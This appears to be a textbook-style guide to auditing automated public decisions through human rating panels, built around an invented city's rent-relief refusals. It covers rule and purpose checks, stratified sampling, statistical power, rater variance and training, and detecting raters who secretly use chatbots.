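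The loss can change an evaluation's conclusions. Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing an AI rater across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. AI raters chosen for their agreement with people's forced answers performed as much as 31 percent worse than those chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. In an earlier version of the paper, they also estimated how many outputs in one dataset were toxic. Under one common cutoff, the estimate doubled if they assumed that 5 percent of "not toxic" answers came from raters who would also have accepted "toxic". These results depend on assumed rates of hidden doubt, because the datasets contained only forced answers. Still, a city's failure rate is the same kind of number as the toxicity estimate, and an auditor who forces answers cannot know how much doubt they conceal.

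Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with a clear instruction to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable, though this takes more effort. For the invented city, it would help to offer two versions of "cannot tell", one for missing facts and one for a gap in the standard. Frequent use of the first would suggest that the city should ask applicants for more information, while frequent use of the second would be a reason for the auditor to go back to the council about the standard. Tired raters may choose either option to avoid deciding, so both should require a short reason.

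The auditor can report the uncertain cases as a range. Suppose raters find that 120 of the 600 refusals fail the purpose check and cannot tell for another 60. The failure rate is then between 20 percent, if all the uncertain refusals pass, and 30 percent, if they all fail.

### What the two checks tell the city to repair

Suppose that the invented city's raters reach a clear answer on every refusal, with these results:

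| | Serves the purpose | Fails the purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 470 | 90 | 560 |
| Breaks a rule | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 480 | 120 | 600 |

A rule check alone would find 40 errors in 600 refusals (6.7 percent), while the purpose check finds 120 failures (20 percent). If the sample is typical of the 10,000 refusals, each year the system turns away about 2,000 tenants the program was meant to help.

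In 90 of the 120 failures, the decision followed the rules exactly, so retraining staff or fixing the software would not help these tenants. The city needs to change the rule or defend it, and it can use the raters' written reasons to decide where to start. If most of the 90 tenants had recently lost a job, the twelve-month average is the likely cause, and the city could try a three-month average on the same files. If many had no written notice because their landlords only threatened them by phone, the city should look at the notice requirement.

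In the 30 refusals that fail both checks, the rule would have helped the tenant if the system had applied it correctly. The cause might be a misread payslip or a fault in the income calculation. The city should reopen these cases at once, since some of the tenants may still be in their homes, and then find and fix the errors. This would deal with a quarter of the purpose failures, but a city that had run only the rule check might fix the same errors and think no problems remained.

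The other ten refusals broke a rule without harming the purpose. For example, the system may have wrongly refused a tenant who met both conditions but whose landlord had already cancelled the debt. The mistake caused no eviction, but the tenant was entitled to a correct decision, and the same software fault could hurt the next applicant. These cases also suggest that the rule may be too generous in places, because following it would have meant paying people who faced no eviction. Checking a sample of approvals would help show whether this is common.

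The remaining 470 refusals need no repair. The auditor should still read some of them in case the raters shared a mistake.

### Testing whether the ratings measure the purpose

All of these figures depend on whether the purpose check is valid, and the auditor needs evidence of that beyond the raters' agreement with one another.

One source is the tenants' eviction records, which the auditor can look up six months after the decisions and compare with the raters' answers to the first question, on the risk of eviction. Suppose raters in the invented city judged that 200 of the 600 refused tenants were at risk and 400 were not. If 60 of the 200 were evicted (30 percent) and only 20 of the 400 (5 percent), the raters' answers helped predict eviction. If the two rates were about equal, the question would need rewriting even if the raters agreed with one another. Google did a more indirect version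 of this test when it compared its IS score with how much people searched. Court records of evictions are incomplete, though, because some tenants leave under pressure before their landlord files a case.

Outcomes are less help with the third question, because no record shows what would have happened if the city had paid a tenant it refused. The income limit allows a partial answer. Tenants just below and just above it are probably much alike, except that the city pays those below it if they have a landlord's notice. If far fewer of the tenants just below the limit are evicted, the payments keep people near the limit in their homes. This comparison provides little evidence about tenants with much higher average incomes, and it fails if applicants adjust their reported income to fall under the limit.

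The auditor should also test whether raters keep the two checks apart. Keough's human raters seem to have merged refusing a request with not flattering the user, which his standard treated as distinct. The correlation between their scores for the two was 0.71, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For the main AI rater on the same 73 responses, the correlation was 0.07.

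Keough argues that the separation is not specific to one model, because three other AI raters also kept the ideas fairly distinct on a larger sample, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.41. This shows how AI models apply his standard, and he accepts that it doesn't settle whether people should also separate the ideas. A panel of relatives couldn't settle that either. But if human raters can't tell two questions apart, the auditor can't treat their answers as two measurements, whatever the standard's author intended.

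In the invented city's table, the correlation between the rule check and the purpose check is about 0.37. Some correlation is expected because the rules serve the purpose in most cases. A correlation near 1 would suggest that raters were treating the two checks as the same question, perhaps by assuming that any lawful refusal must be acceptable. Using separate raters or separate sessions for the two checks would make this less likely.

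The auditor can test the standard more directly by giving the panel files, either collected or written for the test, whose answers the council has agreed on. These should include clear successes, clear failures, and cases where the two checks should give opposite results. The recently unemployed tenant should pass the rule check and fail the purpose check, while the tenant whose landlord cancelled the debt should fail the rule check and pass the purpose check. If raters give both tenants the same answer on both checks, the standard has not made the difference between the checks clear.

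The auditor can also make two copies of a file and change one detail in one of them. Moving the job loss from five weeks ago to three years ago should change raters' answer about sudden loss of income, but making the refusal letter more polite should not change any answer. If politeness changes the purpose score, raters are judging the letter, and the auditor has to correct the standard and rerun the known cases before using it on the 600 refusals.

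## Choosing the decisions to rate and the number of raters

Once the rating standard is fixed, the auditor chooses which decisions the panel will judge and how many people will judge them. These choices determine how close the panel's score is likely to be to the score that all suitable raters would give if they judged every decision.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. The auditor gets a complete list of the period's decisions and has a computer pick from it at random. Most sampling mistakes are made in compiling the list. If the invented city's software records applications that timed out as "withdrawn", and the list covers only approvals and refusals, the audit will miss those tenants however many files the panel reads. The auditor should build the list from the system's logs and draw the sample without the department's help.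 If a sampled file is missing, the auditor should keep the decision in the sample as a "cannot tell", because replacing it would favour decisions with good records.

The invented city approves three quarters of its 40,000 yearly applications, so a simple random sample of 1,200 would contain about 900 approvals and 300 refusals. The auditor may want to know more about the refusals, because they can cause people to lose their homes. She can use stratified sampling, splitting the list into approvals and refusals and drawing 600 at random from each.

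As in the earlier table, 120 of the 600 refusals fail the purpose check (20 percent). Suppose that 30 of the 600 approvals (5 percent) fail it too. An approval fails if the city paid someone the program was not meant for, such as a tenant who faced no eviction. Adding the two counts gives 150 failures in 1,200 decisions, or 12.5 percent, but that is too high because refusals make up half the sample and only a quarter of the city's decisions. The auditor has to weight each group by its real share:

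0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%

The margin of error is calculated with the same weights. The standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies between samples, is the square root of (0.75² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 600 + 0.25² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 600), or about 0.78 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 1.5 points, so the city's failure rate is probably between 7.2 and 10.3 percent. A simple random sample of 1,200 would have had almost the same overall margin, but a margin of 4.5 points instead of 3.2 for refusals alone.

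The auditor should publish the two groups' rates next to the combined rate of 8.75 percent. The combined rate gives a mistaken payment and a mistaken refusal equal weight, and few councils would agree that the two are equally bad.

### Extra sampling of rare, serious cases

Some important decisions rarely turn up in a random sample. Suppose 400 of the invented city's 10,000 refusals went to tenants who had a date in eviction court. A random sample of 600 refusals would include about 24 of them. If 10 of the 24 failed the purpose check, the true failure rate for such tenants could plausibly be from about 20 to 60 percent.

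The auditor could instead draw 200 refusals from these 400 tenants and 400 from the other 9,600. If 80 of the 200 fail, the failure rate for tenants with a court date is 40 percent, give or take about 5 points. To estimate the rate for all refusals, the auditor weights each of these 200 files by 2 and each of the other 400 by 24, because that is how many decisions each file represents. If 76 of the 400 fail, the estimate is (80 × 2 + 76 × 24) / 10,000, or 19.8 percent. Without the weights, it would be 26 percent.

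Very large weights make an estimate unstable. If the auditor rated only 50 of the ordinary refusals, each would stand for 192 decisions, and one changed verdict would move the estimate for all refusals by almost two percentage points. She also has to define the serious group before reading the files, using information that the system records for every application. If she adds cases because they look bad, she cannot work out their chance of selection and so cannot weight them correctly.

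### Why complaints and appeals are not a fair sample

Complaints and appeals are easy to get, but they are an unreliable sample for estimating how often decisions fail, because people choose whether to file them and nobody knows the chance that a particular tenant will appeal. Suppose that the invented city refuses 10,000 tenants and that 2,000 of those refusals fail the purpose check. If 300 of those 2,000 tenants appeal, along with 200 of the other 8,000, an auditor who read only the appeals would find that 60 percent of refusals failed, three times the true rate. If the tenants in the worst trouble were too busy looking for housing to appeal, she might find too few failures instead.

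Trends in appeals are no more reliable. Appeals in the invented city could double in a year because a legal aid office opened, even if the system did not change. They could fall because the city made its appeal form longer, even while the system got worse. Appeals also provide almost no information about mistaken approvals, because tenants rarely contest them.

Complaints are still useful for deciding which groups to sample more heavily. A dozen angry letters about court dates would justify drawing the extra sample described above. The auditor can also treat appealed decisions as a separate group, rate a random selection of them, and weight the result by the group's share of all decisions.

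### How many decisions it takes to detect a change

A sample large enough to estimate one year's failure rate may be too small to compare two years. Suppose the invented city wants to know whether the failure rate among approvals has risen from 5 to 7 percent, which would mean another 600 misdirected payments a year. The auditor has to choose a significance level and a power for the comparison. With a significance level of 5 percent, the auditor will wrongly find a difference 5 percent of the time if the rate hasn't changed. With a power of 80 percent, if the rate has risen to 7 percent, the auditor will detect the change 80 percent of the time.

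These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of decisions for each period is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

With only 600 approvals in each period, the city would detect this rise less than a third of the time, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the rate hadn't risen. The size of the change matters most because the formula squares it. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent takes about 430 decisions in each period, while a rise from 5 to 6 percent takes about 8,200. A city that can't rate 2,200 decisions in each period should state before the audit what larger change it could detect.

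### Why more decisions cannot replace more raters

So far, the calculations have covered only the luck of which decisions the auditor draws. Panels are also subject to luck in who the raters are. If N is the number of items, R the number of different raters and K the number of ratings per item, and each rater does an equal share of the work, then:

variance of the average score = item variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (N × K)

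Variance measures how spread out the scores are, and its square root is in the same units as the scores. Item variance comes from real differences between decisions, and rater variance comes from some raters being harsher than others. Residual variance is everything else, such as a rater's reaction to a particular decision or a lapse of attention.

Increasing the number of items shrinks the item and residual terms but leaves the rater term as it was. Suppose the invented city scores each refusal as 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. The item variance is 0.06, the rater variance 0.01 and the residual variance 0.09. A rater variance of 0.01 means that raters typically differ from the panel's average by about 10 points, so a harsh rater might fail 30 percent of refusals and a lenient one 10 percent. The formula gives these margins for the failure rate:

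| Refusals | Ratings per refusal | Different raters | Total ratings | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 5 | 1,800 | 9.1 points |
| 6,000 | 3 | 5 | 18,000 | 8.8 points |
| 600 | 3 | 30 | 1,800 | 4.3 points |
| 600 | 3 | 100 | 1,800 | 3.1 points |

With five raters, rating ten times as many refusals barely narrows the margin. Sharing the original 1,800 ratings among 30 people cuts it by more than half, although the city has to train 25 more raters. The margins calculated earlier for the city's sample left out the rater term, so they are realistic only for a panel with many raters.

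The auditor should also assign files to raters at random. If one rater judges all the approvals and another all the refusals, and one is harsher than the other, that will look like a difference between the approvals and the refusals.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI models, gives an equation of the same form for comparing systems when every rater scores every item. A rater's general harshness doesn't affect that comparison because it lowers every system's score equally, and only a bias towards a particular system distorts it. Harshness does affect an audit that publishes a failure rate, because a harsh panel will report a higher rate even if it ranks every decision correctly.

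*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) is an extreme example of what happens with too few raters. Three people rated the emojis that language models had produced for 290 sentences. Differences between the raters accounted for 22.1 percent of the variation in scores, while differences between the models, which the benchmark was supposed to measure, accounted for 0.7 percent. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, could move from first place to last depending on which rater was left out. By the paper's calculation, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and three raters could not reach it however many sentences they rated. The figure of 27 is rough, because three people are too few to show precisely how much raters in general differ. Rating emojis is also far more a matter of personal taste than judging whether a tenant recently lost a job.

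### How many ratings each decision needs

Under the formula, collecting one rating per decision is best for estimating an overall failure rate, because with the total number of ratings and the number of raters fixed, spreading the ratings over more decisions shrinks the item term and leaves the other two unchanged. There are still good reasons to collect several ratings per decision.

One is that the audit may act on individual files. The invented city wants to reopen refusals that failed both checks, and it should not rely on one person's opinion for that. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, predicts how reliability grows as ratings accumulate. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the average of K ratings has a reliability of:

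K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, six ratings together have a reliability of 6 × 0.4 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3, or 0.8. Three ratings would give 0.67 and twelve would give 0.89, so the second six add much less than the first. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it does not account for mistakes they share.

Another reason to use several raters is that random mistakes inflate the measured failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose 5 percent of decisions are failures, and each rater misjudges 10 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the good decisions. With one rater per decision, the measured failure rate would be 14 percent, because there are far more good decisions to misjudge than failures. With the majority verdict of three independent raters, it would be about 7.5 percent, and with five, about 5.8 percent.

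The auditor can estimate r from the pilot, but a small pilot may overestimate it. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) allowed for this in *PainterBench* when planning ratings of drawings by AI models. They wanted the averaged ratings to reach a reliability of at least 0.75. A pilot with 30 drawings put single-rater reliability for creativity at 0.33, and at that level seven raters per drawing would be enough. They planned instead for the low end of the estimate's range, 0.21, and used twelve. In the full study, the average of the twelve ratings had a reliability of 0.80. By the Spearman-Brown formula, seven raters would have given about 0.70, below the target.

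When the items being rated hardly differ on a question, the auditor would do better to rewrite the question than to add raters. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), which evaluated conversations with recommendation systems, found that the gains from adding raters shrink quickly and cannot make up for such a question. If single-rater reliability is only 0.05, reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 57 ratings per item.

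### What simulations of rating budgets found

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between covering more items and collecting more ratings per item. They built a simulator because hardly any real dataset has enough ratings per item to test the question directly.

For each item, the simulator draws a set of probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that a person calls a comment toxic. It uses these to generate answers for both the human raters and model A, so A imitates people perfectly. It generates model B's answers from the same probabilities mixed with a set amount of noise, so B is always worse. The researchers then checked whether a given number of items and ratings was enough to tell A from B at 5 percent significance. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 per item.

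They fitted the simulator to five datasets:

- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments, rated by 17,280 people.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety by 123 people.
- D3code has 4,554 items, rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries.
- JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 contain the answers to two different questions about the same 2,000 tweets on work, with five raters per tweet.

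The results depended heavily on how the researchers scored the models. One method, accuracy, reduces each item to its most common answer and counts how often a model's matches the people's. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of answers, so that a comment 6 in 10 people call toxic differs from one that 9 in 10 do. This table gives the smallest total that distinguished the models at one noise level, with the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total:

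| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for at least one scoring method, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. In a companion study of numerical ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures.

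When models are compared by accuracy, rating more items is usually better than collecting more ratings per item, because a majority vote discards most of what extra ratings add. Once it is clear that most people call a comment toxic, another twenty opinions won't change its label. Extra ratings also help the worse model, because its most common answer becomes more likely to match people's even if its answers are distributed differently from theirs. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86 percent of runs with one rating on each of 2,500 items, but in only 41 percent with 100 ratings on each of 25 items, presumably because the two models often tied. JobsQ3 is the exception in the table, probably because its question has twelve possible answers and a few ratings don't reliably show which is the most common.

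An auditor should not copy the largest numbers of ratings per item. The best setting for D3code used 140 ratings for each of about seven items. Seven items were enough in the simulator because the noise affected every item to the same degree. Real systems often fail only on certain kinds of cases. The invented city's system, for example, fails for people who have just lost their jobs, and seven files could easily include none of them. The researchers did not try other kinds of noise, and they had no budget to check their results by collecting new ratings. The paper also reports that confidence intervals for total variation in the five datasets were narrowest with between one and eight ratings per item. For an audit that reports a rate with a margin of error, narrow intervals are more useful than a test of which model is better.

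The original simulator treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly sampled real ratings in two ways, either choosing new raters for each item or following the same raters across items, so that a harsh rater stayed harsh throughout. When raters were followed, the best number of ratings per item for mean absolute error, which also compares the full spread of answers, rose from 40 to 100 in DICES and from 9 to 20 in Toxicity. The total number of ratings needed for Toxicity rose from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error and from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy. The best number per item for DICES might be higher still, since Pandita and colleagues tried no more than 100.

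This fits the variance formula, but not every audit needs 100 ratings per decision. Every rater in DICES judged every conversation, so the number of ratings per conversation always equaled the number of raters. An auditor can vary the two numbers separately by giving each rater a different random batch. The invented city could have 60 people judge 60 decisions each, which would give three ratings for each of its 1,200 decisions. It could then have 15 people judge a random 50 of those decisions to see where opinion is really divided.

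### Repeating the audit

How often to repeat an audit depends on how quickly the system or its surroundings change and how much harm can build up between audits. For a system like the invented city's, a yearly audit is a reasonable minimum, with an extra one whenever the city changes a rule or updates the software, because waiting a full year after a change could allow thousands of bad decisions.

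The auditor can also spread the work over the year by drawing 100 refusals a month. If about 20 percent fail, one month's result has a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large increase in failures but little else. Combining three months reduces the margin to about 4.5 points, and combining a full year reduces it to about 2.3, before allowing for differences between raters. Monthly samples also cover seasonal changes, such as layoffs after the holidays.

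Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the invented city compared each month with a fixed baseline at 5 percent significance, it would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which comparisons can trigger action, perhaps only the yearly one, and treat a significant monthly result as a reason to look more closely.

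Each round needs a new random sample, but the auditor should also include some decisions from the previous round. If the earlier panel failed 20 percent of these repeated files and the current panel fails 25 percent, the current panel is probably harsher, and a similar rise among the new files may have nothing to do with the system. The auditor also needs the repeated files to compare old scores with new ones if the rating standard has changed.

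### Setting the action threshold in advance

Before anyone sees a score, the council should decide what result will make it act. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can argue that a 20 percent failure rate is normal, or that 5 percent is a scandal. Suppose the invented city's council resolves to suspend the twelve-month income average if more than 15 percent of refusals fail the purpose check. It could base that threshold on the failure rate when caseworkers made the decisions, or on how well another rule does on files that raters have already judged. Without such a basis, the threshold will be hard to defend.

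The council also has to say what happens when the margin of error crosses the threshold. A result of 20 percent, give or take 3.2 points, is clearly above 15 percent, but a result of 17 percent, give or take 3 points, might not be. If the city acts only when the whole range is above 15 percent, the department can avoid action by paying for a smaller sample. With 100 refusals instead of 600, the same 20 percent would have a range of 12 to 28 percent, and the city would not act. If the system passes only when the whole range is below 15 percent, a small sample makes it harder for the system to pass. The second rule suits the invented city better, because an eviction is much harder to undo than an unnecessary review.

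Two levels of response can make the choice less stark. The council could order an investigation whenever the estimate is above 15 percent and suspend the rule only if the whole range is above 15 percent. The written decision should also specify how "cannot tell" answers count, who has to act and by what date. Individual tenants shouldn't have to wait for this process. If the panel finds a refused tenant with a court date next week, the city should reopen that case the same day, whatever the overall rate is.

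## Recruiting, training, checking and paying raters

Sample-size formulas assume that every rater reads the file and applies the standard. Whether raters do so depends on whom the auditor hires, how she trains and checks them, and whether their pay rewards care or speed.

### Experts, members of the public and people affected by the system

The three questions in the invented city's purpose check require different kinds of knowledge. Judging whether a tenant was likely to face eviction within 60 days takes an expert, such as a housing lawyer, who knows how fast the local court moves and which notices landlords tend to follow up. Most other people would be guessing.

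Experts are expensive. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some projects rating ChatGPT's answers pay more than $50 an hour, and a practising lawyer would probably want more. Experts can also bring habits from their work, as caseworkers used to the twelve-month average might.

Trained members of the public can do the rule check and judge whether a tenant lost income suddenly, because both depend on dates and amounts in the file. They cost less; American search raters earn around $15 an hour. But they need the training. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers, people hired online for short tasks, labelled texts that other human coders had also labelled. The crowd workers agreed with those coders less than the coders agreed with one another, even on the tasks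 where coding was more reliable.

People who have been behind on rent are well placed to judge whether a payment would have let a tenant stay. They may know, for instance, that some landlords take the money and evict anyway. They are also the best judges of whether a refusal letter makes sense to the person who receives it. They should earn the same hourly rate as other raters, but the city would have to spend more to recruit them, and might also need to pay for interpreters and childcare. Some will have a stake in the result, so nobody should rate files from their own building or while their application is pending.

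If the panel mixes these groups, the auditor should publish a separate failure rate for each. Suppose caseworkers in the invented city fail 12 percent of a set of refusals and former applicants fail 30 percent. The average, 21 percent, describes neither group and hides a disagreement the council should know about.

### Training and checking the panel

Raters begin by studying the standard and taking an entry test, as Google's do. Cyrus Shepard, a search marketing specialist who got himself hired as a Google rater, failed the test when he tried it without studying. In *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, he says he prepared for about two weeks, on and off. The invented city's standard would be far shorter than Google's, so two days of preparation might be enough. On the second day, trainees could rate a dozen practice files alone and then discuss their answers.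 The discussion shows which trainees reached the right answer for a bad reason, and it can't distort the audit because the practice ratings aren't counted.

Once the real work starts, the auditor mixes in gold items, which are files with an agreed answer that look like all the others. A few gold items are weak evidence of how good a rater is. For example, an auditor might retrain anyone who gets fewer than 80 percent of them right. A good rater, who gets 90 percent right in the long run, could still fall below that threshold by chance on a few items, and a poor one, who gets 70 percent right, could pass.

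| Gold items per rater | Good raters wrongly sent for retraining | Poor raters who slip through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 4% | 24% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 11% |

Twenty gold items is a fair compromise, provided that some are difficult, because a careless rater will pass if they are all obvious. Files on which reasonable people differ make bad gold items, since a rater could lose her job for a defensible answer. Raters should also be able to challenge the key. The auditor shouldn't replace gold items with a bonus for agreeing with the majority, because raters would then try to guess what the others will say.

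The panel rates anchor items more than once during an audit to show whether its judgement has drifted, much as files repeated from one round to the next show drift between rounds. Anchor items don't need an agreed answer. Raters may grow harsher after weeks of sad cases, or stop noticing details that struck them at first. To keep raters from remembering their earlier answers, the auditor can split the panel at random into two halves. One half rates anchor set A in the first week and set B in the last, and the other half does the reverse.

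Every rater should also submit a first rating before seeing anyone else's. For a 2025 Guardian investigation, reposted in full in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's AI products. One anonymous rater told her that when two people disagreed, they met to settle on an answer, and "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing theirs. This is a single account, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Seeing another answer can also sway raters when nobody pressures them. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw an AI model's suggested labels shifted their own towards them. They felt more confident but worked no faster. When the researchers then used these labels to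 grade AI models, the models' scores rose, in one case by 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Discussion after the first rating can still help, since one rater may have spotted a document that another missed. The auditor should keep both the original and revised answers to see who tends to defer to whom.

Tight time limits easily undo good training. One rater Bansal interviewed had 30 minutes per task at first, but six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words or more. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, started with less than a week of training and heard that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that went over the limit.

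The invented city could avoid this by timing the pilot, paying by the hour, and capping the number of files a rater may judge in a day. The cap protects against the opposite problem, a rater who rushes through forty files to finish early.

### Rating outside one's expertise

In December 2024, the technology site TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had changed its instructions to people rating Gemini, Google's chatbot. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes both versions. Raters had previously skipped any prompt that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge.

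Google's spokesperson, Shira McNamara, replied that raters review answers for content and also give useful feedback on style, format and other factors. She added that their ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms, but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work.

McNamara has a point about style, since someone who knows no chemistry can tell whether an answer is readable. Also, if raters skip every hard prompt and no expert rates them, the score will cover only the easy ones. Her reply is less convincing about accuracy. One rater in the Guardian investigation said he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics although he had "no knowledge" of either. Combining such ratings doesn't correct them if non-experts share the same mistakes. The required notes could solve the problem if Google uses them to exclude those raters from the accuracy score, but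 Google did not say whether it does.

In the invented city, a rater who meets an unfamiliar court document should answer the questions she can and mark any she can't as needing an expert. The software then sends only the marked questions to a housing lawyer. This keeps the decision in the sample without making the rater guess.

### Raters who use AI to do the rating

A rater with a dull file and access to a chatbot will be tempted to let the chatbot do the rating. If many raters do this, the auditor will think she has five independent opinions on a file when all five came from the same model.

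On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors improving OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do that work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. Two of the three said that people had been dismissed for using AI, and one contractor shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

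The contractors who review other people's ratings work under stricter instructions. They may not use AI, even for grammar or translation, or AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell a suspected rater which clue raised the suspicion. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to cheating in a different way, by sometimes choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose.

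Cox's sources describe AI use as common, but they give no rate. Studies elsewhere have found very different rates. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, used a language model to summarise a text. Chatbots are very well suited to summarising, so the rate was probably lower for other work.

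The most direct measurement of how often paid online participants use AI in their work comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also did paid studies on Prolific, a recruitment platform for researchers, and matched the chats by time to 712,930 pieces of submitted work. About 68 percent of the users had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1 percent of the submissions. Twenty-one people, 5 percent of the group, accounted for 64 percent of the assisted work.

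Three other findings are more worrying for an audit. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which is the kind of work a panel does. Assistance was more likely on longer and better-paid tasks, and a 20-minute tenant file is long for online work. Researchers also almost never noticed the assistance, and approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly banned AI. The true rate may also be somewhat higher than 1 percent, because Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT use and most of the participants used other AI services too. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users are probably more likely than other workers to cheat with it.

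The recruitment platform seems to greatly affect how many participants use AI to answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same short survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8 percent of the Prolific group and 83.7 percent of the MTurk group as likely AI users. The samples are small and no one can be sure which answers came from a chatbot, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

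Xu and Malkin also compared ways of catching AI use:

- Copying the survey's text and pasting in text from elsewhere was the most useful sign. Together with people's own admissions, it flagged every response that the researchers suspected after reading through all the data.
- Asking people directly worked only on MTurk, where 39 percent admitted it. Nobody on Prolific did.
- Two researchers who judged the answers by eye missed 11 people whom the first two signs had flagged, and suspected 6 whom they hadn't.
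- Counting how often people switched browser tabs produced many false alarms and many misses.
- Speed was no help. Suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference could be chance.

The last result should worry anyone who relies on fast work as a warning sign, as OpenAI's reviewers and many academics do. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Fast work is a good reason to check whether a rater is taking care, but a slow rater may still be using a chatbot.

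Attempts to stop workers using AI also only partly succeed. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so roughly halved its use on a summarising task. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 Prolific workers asked to avoid it, but only four of the 50 in the comparison group had used it. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5 percent of workers still appeared to use AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

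Most of these methods analyse written text, so they can't detect a rater who copies a chatbot's verdict by clicking a button. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a method for detecting such copying in labelling tasks with no known right answers. It builds on peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers help predict other workers' answers. The new method gives credit only for information that a language model could not have supplied. It detected low-effort cheating in tests on real datasets, but it can't yet reliably distinguish cheating from sensible use of AI as an aid.

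The invented city has a simpler option. Its files contain payslips and court papers, so raters should read them on locked-down computers with no access to a chatbot, which protects both the ratings and the tenants' privacy. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies read real users' conversations, which can include sensitive personal details. A rater could still photograph the screen and give the photo to a chatbot, so the auditor might also write a few fictional files on which popular chatbots give the wrong answer. The auditor should look more closely at any rater who repeatedly makes the chatbot's mistake.

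Whoever runs the panel shouldn't dismiss a rater over a single warning sign. Suppose raters use AI for 1 percent of ratings, and a test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 ratings, it would flag 80 made with AI and 495 made without it, so only about one flag in seven would be right. A pattern across many ratings by the same person is much stronger evidence, and it should often be visible because a few people seem to do most of the cheating.

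### Pay, layoffs and working conditions

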